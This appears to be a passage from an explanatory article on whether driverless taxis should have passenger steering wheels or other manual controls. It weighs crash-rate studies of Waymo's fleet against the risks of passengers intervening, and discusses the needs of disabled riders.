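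### Would a steering wheel make passengers safer?

Some people want to keep manual controls as a last resort. If the software fails and the connection is down, the passengers may be the only ones who can act in time. The stranded passengers in Wuhan had to wait for the police or step out onto the road. If a car is heading for floodwater, there may be only seconds to stop it, and any adult could do that with a brake pedal.

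The opposing argument is that passengers would cause more crashes than they prevented. They may be unlicensed, drunk or children, and they have usually been looking at a phone. Even Tesla's paid remote staff have hit things while driving at walking or jogging pace. A passenger who grabs the wheel at 40 mph because the car is braking oddly could turn a harmless error into a fatal crash.

Like any override, a steering wheel has to prevent more harm than it adds. In an invented example, a taxi makes one dangerous error per 10 million miles, and passengers catch 5% of these errors, since most aren't watching. The wheel then prevents one crash per 200 million miles, or one per 40 million five-mile rides. If even two passengers in those 40 million rides caused an equally bad crash by interfering, the wheel would make things worse.

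The result depends heavily on how safe the cars already are. In 2025, Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues published a comparison of human drivers with Waymo's cars over 56.7 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. They based the human benchmark on police crash records and traffic data from the same areas, adjusted to reflect the streets where Waymo drives, and counted crashes regardless of fault. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than the human benchmark, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

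An analysis from Hunter College in New York reaches almost the opposite conclusion. It puts Waymo's serious crash rate at 1.5 times that of New York's taxi and ride-hailing drivers, and at over three times in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to Walford (2026) in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*. Professional drivers are a sensible benchmark for a taxi, but New York drivers are an odd one for Phoenix because New York's traffic is slow.

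The two results also seem inconsistent. If both studies used the same definitions, New York's drivers would have about a tenth as many serious crashes per mile as average drivers in Waymo's cities. That is implausible, so the studies probably count serious crashes differently. Waymo's comparison is the better evidence because it matches the locations, though it comes from the company.

It supports part of the case against passenger controls, because a safer car makes fewer errors that a passenger could correct, but it leaves out a lot.

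- It covers ordinary streets, not motorways, where Waymo's cars later drove into closed lanes.
- Its data end in January 2025, before the flood and school-bus failures of the following 15 months.
- A blocked ambulance or an illegally passed school bus doesn't count unless there is a crash.
- Waymo's cars had remote advisers throughout, so the results don't show how safe the software would be alone.

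It also contains no evidence about how passengers would behave with a wheel in front of them. Waymo's cars have one, but passengers aren't allowed to use it. The comparison also applies to Waymo, not Tesla, whose driverless fleet has covered a few million miles at most. That is far too few to show whether its rate of serious crashes is above or below that of human drivers.

The case against giving passengers a steering wheel is strong while the car is moving, but weaker once it has stopped and can't contact anyone. The passenger then knows that something is wrong, has time to look around and needs to move the car only a few metres. A company could offer a simple control that works only then, at walking pace and with automatic braking on. A drunk passenger could still misuse it, so it might be better to reserve it for emergency crews and field staff. A Cybercab can at least be fitted with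 a steering wheel, as Tesla's temporary ones show.

### Riders who cannot drive

Manual controls are of little use to a blind passenger, and a passenger with limited use of the arms may be unable to operate them. If the law required someone on board who could take over, these passengers would need a companion and would lose much of the independence that a driverless taxi can give them. They have a strong interest in cars that are safe without a passenger's help.

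Disabled passengers also have needs that a steering wheel wouldn't meet. A stop button only on a touchscreen is hard for a blind passenger to find, and a deaf passenger can't use a voice call to support. Following an instruction to leave a stalled car is dangerous for a passenger who can't see the traffic and may be impossible for a wheelchair user. The passenger in the flood climbed out through a window, which not everyone can do. A human taxi driver can get out and help, but a driverless service needs buttons that passengers can feel, support by both speech and text, and a crew that can arrive quickly when someone can't leave the car alone.
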